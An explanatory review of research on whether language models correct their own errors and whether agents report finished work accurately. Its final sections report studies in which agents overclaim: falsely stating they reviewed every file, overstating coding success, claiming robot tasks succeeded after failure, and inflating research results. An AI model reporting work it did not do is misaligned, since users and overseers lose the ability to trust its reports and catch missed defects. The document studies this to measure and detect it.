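A developer has to decide whether to use a model's revised answer without knowing which answer is right. Zhang's study, published in September 2026, compares three policies: keeping every first answer, accepting every revision, and revising selectively. It tests 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics, and questions about whether given correlations support a causal claim. Not every model has results on every test, so the study covers 82 combinations of model and test.

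Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 cases. It did worst on the reading questions, where it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to choose which answers the model should revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. The gate runs before any revision, so skipping a revision also saves computation. The table shows four contrasting results.

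| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal claims | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, the gate kept many useful revisions and blocked many harmful ones. For Llama, revision alone produced nearly all the gain. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate blocked revisions that would have gained almost 28 points. A gate should therefore have to beat both always keeping the first answer and always accepting the revision. Comparing it with the first answers alone would credit it with improvements that revision would have made anyway.

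Zhang also used a procedure that chose one of the three policies for each model and test. The chosen policy did worse than never revising in 10 of the 82 cases. The selective results are also provisional, because Zhang can't confirm that the questions used to tune every gate were separate from those used to measure its accuracy.

The large gains in mathematics may again partly reflect weak first drafts. Before revision, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9%, on the same benchmark where GPT-3.5 scored about 76% in 2023. Such low scores suggest that the format or length limit of the first answer held these models back, so revision may have helped partly by giving them another chance to work the problem out.

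The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Prompts that pushed the models harder to change their answers increased the number of right answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers made right.

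### Do stronger models correct themselves less?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models each attempt 500 school mathematics problems and then try to correct the ones they got wrong. The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls an accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek-Chat, with 94% accuracy, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29.1%).

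DeepSeek had only 30 errors to revise, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' results. The models also revised different errors. DeepSeek had already solved the easier problems, so the rest were probably harder, and a few may have had faulty answer keys.

A calculation shows how this could create the paradox. Suppose GPT-3.5 also failed DeepSeek's 30 problems and corrected five of them, as DeepSeek did. If it then corrected 40 of its other 138 errors, or 29%, its overall correction rate would be the observed 26.8%. GPT-3.5 would look better at self-correction even though it did no better on the problems both models had failed.

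Li similarly suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, and reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, so these figures are weak evidence. Stav and colleagues' results don't show that recovery rates generally fall as models get stronger. On multiple-choice BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model, and its recovery rate was 25%, higher than Haiku's 20% and DeepSeek V3.1's 11%.

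Li's experiment also tested corrections only when the first answer was wrong, so it couldn't measure how often a second look makes a right answer wrong. With repeated attempts, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors over up to three rounds, but this result overstates the benefit because in real use the model would have had to review its right answers too.

### Second thoughts inside the working

Reasoning models often review an answer without being asked. They may reach an answer in their written working, write something like "wait, let me check", and continue. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this adds. They collected 3,427 pieces of working from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every point where the working reached a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of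 its marks correct. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer already reached, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

A right answer needs no correction, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that reflection fails. A better test is to remove reflection. Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a detector found a first answer, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection had therefore reduced errors by about a fifth, net of any right answers it spoiled. Stopping early used 29.9% fewer tokens, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a hard American competition, fell by 5.8 points.

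Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that four open models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. About 85% to 95% of the models' checks on intermediate steps merely confirmed the earlier step. The researchers used records of past checks to skip those unlikely to help, which cut token use by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checks made after the answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by fixing the format.

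*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable result when comparing the first complete solution in the working with the alternatives that followed. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, later solutions turned a right answer wrong in 15.5% of cases and a wrong one right in 5.4%, excluding cases where both were right. This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' test of the same model on the same competition, where accuracy was 70.8% with full reflection and 65.0% when the model stopped at its first answer. The two studies divide the working differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Kang and colleagues' comparison is more useful for deciding whether to let a model continue, because it measures the final answers.

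If reflection corrects so little, it is less clear why training on long reasoning improves models. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning cut off at different points, from just after the first answer to just after the sixth. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction.

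### When someone points out the fault

Comparing revision with and without feedback helps show whether a model struggles to find faults or to fix them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and a language model marks the answers against it.

Without guidance, the proprietary reasoning models' scores changed by −0.8 to +2.6 points over five rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and scored only 31.3%, so it had plenty of room to improve. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Part of that rise came from following instructions, because many checklists come from a reference answer and the feedback can reveal what the answer should contain. Still, the model could meet nearly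 all the requirements once it knew what they were.

How much a second look helps without guidance also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on these problems but improved its answers to the 2024 AIME. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Stav and colleagues tested the leading models of December 2026, so newer models may do better without guidance.

Models don't always correct their errors, even with detailed feedback. In *CCTU* (2026), agents have to use tools while obeying a set of constraints, and a program explains each violation to them. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, and every other model corrected less than 60%, including OpenAI's o3 at 18.6%. Turning on extended reasoning helped some models correct themselves but made others worse at it. *CCTU* attributes the declines to models persisting with a wrong approach as they reason for longer.

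## Why do models miss errors of their own that they catch elsewhere?

An agent that rereads its delivery schedule can fail to notice that something is wrong (detection), to find the faulty entry (location) or to fix it without creating a new fault (correction). Correction is still a problem for recent models. In *SIRIS* (2026), a review corrected 17 of GPT-5.6 Terra's choices but introduced 15 new errors.

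A model can succeed at one of the three steps while failing at another. In the experiment on older models described above, Li found that Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. Many of those corrections can't have come from spotting a fault, so the model was probably solving the problem again and getting a different answer. Li also had the models say where their error was and then gave them that location as a hint. This lowered Haiku's correction rate from 29.1% to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's from 26.8% to 15.5%, perhaps because a wrong location directs the model to a step that was already correct.

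An error can also be detectable from a model's activations even when the model fails to correct it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a small classifier on a model's activations to flag steps that probably contained an arithmetic error. Of the 200 flagged steps, 178 were wrong. When the researchers asked the model to recheck those steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors.

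### Scoring a critique by what it repairs

Critiques are hard to grade because many different comments on a solution can be useful. Some benchmarks grade only the verdict, which is whether the model correctly called the solution right or wrong. But a critic can correctly call a schedule wrong and still blame the wrong driver. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from one such benchmark and found that 32% of those with the correct verdict were poor.

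RealCritic therefore has the model write a critique and a corrected solution, and gives credit only if the corrected answer is correct. It uses eight sets of problems, five in mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions. Each model criticises its own answers and a fixed set of solutions from other models, about half of which are wrong. The table shows the average share of correct answers before and after the critique.

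| Model | Own answers, before | Own answers, after | Others' solutions, before | Others' solutions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 50% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 50% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 50% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 50% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 50% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 50% | 65.6% |

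Every model improved on other models' solutions, and all but o1-mini made their own answers worse. This doesn't by itself show that models are blind to their own errors, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Many of the wrong solutions from other models are to problems the critic can solve, whereas its own errors are all on problems it has just failed. GPT-4o, for example, solved 94.9% of the school mathematics problems itself, so it could correct most of the other models' wrong solutions simply by solving those problems again.

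Four of the six models got fewer answers right after criticising another model's solution than when they solved the same problems from scratch. GPT-4o, for example, got 55.1% right after criticising and 58.6% from scratch. The other models' solutions seem to have misled these four about as often as they helped.

o1-mini was the exception, but its average gain came from two sets of problems on which its first answers were unusually bad. On one of them, college mathematics, it first scored 20.1%, while the other models scored 40% to 46%, and it rose to 44.1% after reviewing its answers. Without those two sets, its average change would have been −2.9 points instead of +3.3. Weak first answers may explain this gain, as they did in some of the earlier studies of revision.

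*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models check individual steps in solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at spotting errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may just have been harder to spot. To isolate the effect of authorship, a test has to show the model the same error twice, once as its own and once as somebody else's.

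### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss errors of their own that they catch elsewhere by changing where the error appears in a conversation. In one condition, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1 and adds that it is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's mistake at some length, but when the mistake was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

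The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. A blind spot of zero means the location of the error made no difference. If the model never corrects the error in the user's message, the formula divides by zero, so Tsui sets the blind spot to zero in that case.

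Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes a language model had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

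| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Since the error is the same in both conditions, missing knowledge can't explain the gap. The models could correct most of these errors but didn't when the error was in their own reply. However, individual models varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, recovered from 0.4%.

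Like Li's experiment, the test of "Wait" used only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the word would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Tsui acknowledges another limit of the design. Moving the error from the user's message to the model's reply changes both who appears to have made it and whether the model is starting a new reply or continuing an existing one. A model may leave "The answer is 3" uncorrected partly because the reply already looks finished. The model isn't asked to check anything, so the benchmark measures whether models correct themselves unprompted, not how well they review their work on request.

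### What training leaves out

Tsui looked for the cause in the examples developers use for post-training. In five widely used collections of ordinary training examples, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical counts are 30 and 170. Some of the difference arises because reasoning examples are much longer. People who write or choose answers for training also tend to prefer polished ones without false starts, so a model trained on ordinary examples sees few cases of someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

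To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples, and the model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so it seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

Part of this fall comes from the way the formula works. On the school problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but dropped from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. That drop makes the blind spot smaller without making the model any better at correcting itself. Without it, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%, so most of the improvement still comes from better self-correction.

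Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors. The Qwen3 models allow the clearest comparison because they can work with or without extended reasoning. When the error was in its own reply, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% right answers without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" without turning on reasoning gave 86.8%. These results suggest that the leading models of 2026, which are mostly reasoning models, are much less likely to leave such errors uncorrected.

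Tsui also found that the activations of two small models differed consistently between the two conditions. Subtracting this difference while Llama processed the error in its own reply raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moves the activations in that direction, so it must trigger corrections in some other way.

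*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a later study of the same effect, compared several ways of getting a model to flag a false claim in its own earlier work. Presenting the claim as someone else's helped more than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim. The gains were mainly in models without reasoning training, and each setting had only 30 cases. The method also works only if someone has already found the false claim, which is often the hardest part.

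### Errors the models really made

The models in Tsui's main test had not made the errors themselves, even when the errors appeared in their replies. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made in their own answers and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the set of problems. Across all six combinations, they corrected about 74 of 988, or 7.5%.

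The blind-spot formula is useless here because the models had corrected none of these errors in their original replies, so even one success with the user's version would give a blind spot of 100%. Comparing planted errors with natural ones is more useful. When the error was in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer for 65.2% of the errors planted in school mathematics, but for only 4.3% to 10.8% of its own errors.

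Models probably miss more of their own errors because those errors cluster in problems they find hard, while a planted error can be in a problem they find easy. Some of the models' own errors came from competition problems that would be too hard for a small model to correct, whoever had made the mistake. But even when Tsui left out the two hardest sources in one collection, the models corrected only 10.5% to 12.5% of the errors.

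Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, since they may have had knowledge they didn't use. Even so, Tsui points out that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models overlook their own errors in practice. Presenting these three models' errors as someone else's would have fixed fewer than one in nine. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might catch more.

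Presenting work as someone else's may still help when the model has to rate it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same action more leniently when the conversation presents it as something they have just done, although simply telling them that they did it has little effect.

### Choosing among one's own answers

A model can avoid having to repair an answer by writing several answers to the same problem and choosing one. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) with 86 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini gave eight answers to each problem. At least one was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a right answer on only 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it had written a right answer but picked a wrong one.

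To judge how good these choices were, Jain compares them with the accuracy of a single answer. The headroom is the most that perfect choices could add:

headroom = share of problems with at least one right answer − accuracy of a single answer

share recovered = (accuracy of the chosen answers − accuracy of a single answer) / headroom

GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, which implies that a single answer was right 34.7% of the time. The headroom was therefore 54.7 − 34.7 = 20.0 points, and the model's choices gained 41.9 − 34.7 = 7.2 points:

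7.2 / 20.0 = 36%

The model's judgement was better than picking at random, but it recovered only just over a third of the possible gain. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 43%. Taking the most common answer didn't solve the problem either.

Jain also had other models make the choice. Accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with self-selection when a stronger model from another family chose, and 2.3 points lower when a weaker model did. These differences may be due to chance, since they amount to only three and two problems out of 86.

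*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from a different family improved results more than self-checking or checking by another model from the same family, and that the benefit was smaller when the two models were more alike. Similar models presumably make similar mistakes and accept the same wrong answers.

The same study found that reasoning training made models gain less from checking their own answers but more from checking answers from another model family. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. Both could be true if reasoning models correct their easy mistakes while they work, so the errors left in their finished answers are mostly ones they can't recognise.

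### One standard for writing, another for judging

A model's review of its own work can also go wrong if it applies a concept differently when writing than when judging. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this by having a model write an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and asking it in a separate query whether the example fit the concept. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) expanded the idea into 12 tests and ran them on ten models and 491 concepts.

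In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is the right answer, then answers the new question. It is consistent if it chooses "none of the above". In another test, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed its attributes, and then said the line did not have all of them.

Some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, so the scores correct for chance:

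consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score measures how often a model agrees with itself, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, 90% agreement gives a score of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 on the "none of the above" test. When the models wrote a right answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judged it, they averaged −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

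These tests compare the model only with itself, so they need no answer key, but a model can score well by being wrong in the same way twice. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions.

This pattern appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, mistakes were not significantly more likely on the concepts it applied most consistently. The study covered only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. The association also weakened substantially when the test of incomplete reasoning was left out, and a model that tends to say yes to everything would look consistent on many of the tests. The study doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes,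 but it gives developers a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as evidence that the answer is right.

### Ignorance, habit or favouritism?

Missing knowledge is the best explanation for most of the natural errors. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed their own solutions to materials science problems and made 342 answers worse and 233 better. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model usually repeated it (56.1%) or replaced it with another wrong answer (28.1%). Checking such a solution often takes nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem, so a model that lacked the knowledge to solve it still lacks that knowledge on review.

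Models correct some errors in a user's message but miss the same errors in their own replies because of how they were trained. Tsui's experiment is good evidence for this, because a small amount of further training removed most of the difference. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to solve problems didn't make it better at checking its answers, while training it to check them also made it better at solving problems. Developers who reward only right answers therefore can't count on the model also becoming good at checking them.

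The evidence for favouritism comes mostly from studies in which models judge competing answers. It is harder to interpret, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate deserved preference from bias, and found that much of the preference was deserved. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at, but reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

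A model that prefers its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself, because a judge that can't solve a question may approve a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by checking how the same judge treated another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, although those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total preference measured. Some favouritism is therefore real, but earlier studies counted many cases that could be explained by the judge being unable to solve the question.

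The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent has double-booked a driver through a slip, it may notice the error when given the schedule in a new conversation as someone else's work. If it has misunderstood the rules on drivers' hours, it will probably misunderstand them again in the new conversation, and a different model or a program that checks the hours is more likely to find the error.

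## Do agents judge and report their finished work accurately?

The agent delivers its schedule with a short report, in which it might state that it has checked all twenty stops against the customers' opening hours. The wholesaler will probably read the report and accept the schedule without looking at the record of what the agent did.

Most of the self-critique tests described so far use problems with a known answer, so a program can check whether a model judged its own work correctly. A security review or a research proposal has no single right answer. Researchers can still check the agent's report against the record of its actions to see whether it did the work it describes, or compare its judgement of the work's quality with that of experts.

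An agent can fail to check something and also fail to disclose that it didn't check. Suppose it should compare twenty stops with their opening hours but compares only twelve. If it reports that it checked twelve of the twenty, its work is incomplete but its report is accurate. If it claims to have checked them all, or doesn't disclose that it skipped eight, its report is also misleading.

### Unread files

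Researchers call it overclaiming when an agent reports work that the record of its actions shows it did not do. In September 2026, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured it with OverclaimBench. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
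- a review of the settings of a cloud system (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan based on a software team's backlog (519 files)

The largest collection fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models in the test. It fills 76% of the smallest window.

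The criterion for whether an agent has read a file is lenient. A file counts as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file, even as part of a search result. Files read by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, also count.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files but reported that it had read all of them in full.

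A language model then compared the reports from these incomplete runs with the lists of unread files. Agents admitted that they had left files unread in 19.6% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention it in 27.5%, and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and false claims as misleading, a total of 80.4%. The last three columns of the table show shares of each model's incomplete runs.

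| Model | Runs that opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
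| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The ranking depends on whether saying nothing about a gap counts against a model. Grok 4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so it drops to fifth place when omissions count. Claude Opus 5 rises from eighth place to first because it always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed a full review.

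A test that counted only false statements would reward vague reports. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" after opening only 136 of them. That was true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Terra had read them all. The task instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review, so an agent that didn't say what it had left unread also omitted information it had been asked for.

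GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 opened every file about equally often, in 41 and 39 of 100 runs each, but Opus was much more likely to disclose when it hadn't. It did so in 25 of 61 such runs, compared with 3 of 59 for Sol.

Smyth and colleagues had the grader, Claude Opus 4.8, grade each report eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of reports. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, so the total share of misleading reports is more reliable than the share of either type. However, repeating the grading can't show whether the grader is biased towards Claude models, one of which did best.

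These rates come from demanding tasks and shouldn't be applied to all work by agents. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks unusually hard for that model. But the lenient criterion also misses some shallow reading. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

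### Missed defects

To see whether incomplete reviews did harm, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They also recorded which lines an agent would have to read to find each defect.

Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Among those that didn't, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, agents that didn't mention the unopened files missed 42.0%, and agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed 76.8%. The last figure is the highest partly because many of the admissions came in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. False claims therefore don't make agents miss defects. Reading matters far more, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

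The false claim is harmful because a user who believes the review is complete has no reason to have someone check the 113 unread proofs.

Agents sometimes read a defective line without noticing the defect. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the file.

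Agents left files unread less often when they used subagents, but when they did leave files unread, their reports were more often misleading. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, agents left files unread in 195 of 600 runs, down from 342. Among these incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But because there were far fewer incomplete runs, the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. The runs that remained incomplete may have been unusual, so the higher percentage doesn't prove that subagents made agents less candid.

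None of these results shows that an agent meant to mislead anyone. The test compares the report with the record, whatever the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful if the grader can't see whether the agent did the work, but they didn't test this explanation.

### What developers complain about

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues searched real conversations between developers and coding agents for claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after the developer challenged them. They sorted 339 such claims into four types, and a few claims belong to more than one.

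| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported that it was done, but had sent its changes to the wrong place. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent stated the cause of a silent audio player as fact without having isolated it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was running well, but the health check was of an older version. |

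Many of these agents had done real work. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong place had passed 225 tests, so nobody could tell from the test results that its report was wrong.

The percentages don't show how common each type of error is. A claim entered the collection only if the developer noticed a problem and complained, and the agent then conceded. Developers soon find out when a program doesn't work, but they may never test an explanation of why it broke. Suppose agents make 100 false claims of success and 100 false explanations, and developers catch 60 of the false success claims but only 10 of the false explanations. Success claims would make up 86% of the complaints, even though the two errors were equally common. The complaints also can't show how often agents make false claims overall, because they leave out reports that nobody challenged.

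To estimate that, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled another 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained, and compared them with the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). The published results imply that about one in five of the individual claims they could settle was false or unsupported. The conversations come from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rates may differ in company software. The researchers also couldn't settle some claims from the records, so they may have missed errors in the sample.

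Current models can find many of these errors when they have the record and are told to check it. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. With a procedure based on the four types of error, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. An agent could run this check before delivering a report, but Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether doing so makes reports more accurate.

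### Claiming success after a failure

An agent can describe its actions accurately and still be wrong about whether they worked. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with 25 simulated robot tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from one arm to the other. The agent controls the robot by calling tools or writing programs, sees the results through cameras, and decides when to stop. It then states whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the outcome. The table shows what three agents reported after failed attempts.

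| Agent | Failed attempts (of 75) | Reported failure | Claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, or 15%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 36%.

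Some agents reached a limit on time or actions before they could give a verdict, and including those attempts distorts the comparison. Among the failures with a verdict, Claude Opus 5 made false claims 48% of the time both in Claude Code (11 of 23) and in the benchmark's own harness (13 of 27). Astra did so in 3 of 17, or 18%. When the attempts without a verdict are included, Claude Opus 5's rates fall to 26.8% in Claude Code and 34.2% in the benchmark's harness, so it appears to make fewer false claims in Claude Code.

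Lyu and colleagues also call these false claims overclaiming, but they differ from those in OverclaimBench. A robot agent must judge from images whether an object is in place, and it may misjudge what it sees, whereas an agent that reviews files has a record of which ones it opened. The robot agent must also answer a direct question about whether it succeeded, so it can't leave the problem out of its report.

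Comparing an agent's report with its records can miss a failure to check the work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared 61 of the final reports with the builders' own records. Nine reports (15%) claimed the work was complete when the records contradicted this, yet most of the finished agents worked badly. In eleven builds, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases its builder could see, but these agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. Their builders could have reported success without contradicting any record, because they had never run the cases that would fail.

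Agents can also report research results too favourably. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. This may reflect poor judgement rather than poor disclosure, since Epoch AI found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work.

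### Judging research proposals

Epoch AI could measure how well the new training methods worked, but a proposal that no one has carried out has no results to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) therefore compares models' judgements with those of researchers. In this benchmark, a model reads two proposals for research on AI safety and picks the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so most of the models weren't judging their own work. But a model that can't recognise a weak proposal from another model is unlikely to recognise one of its own.

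Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

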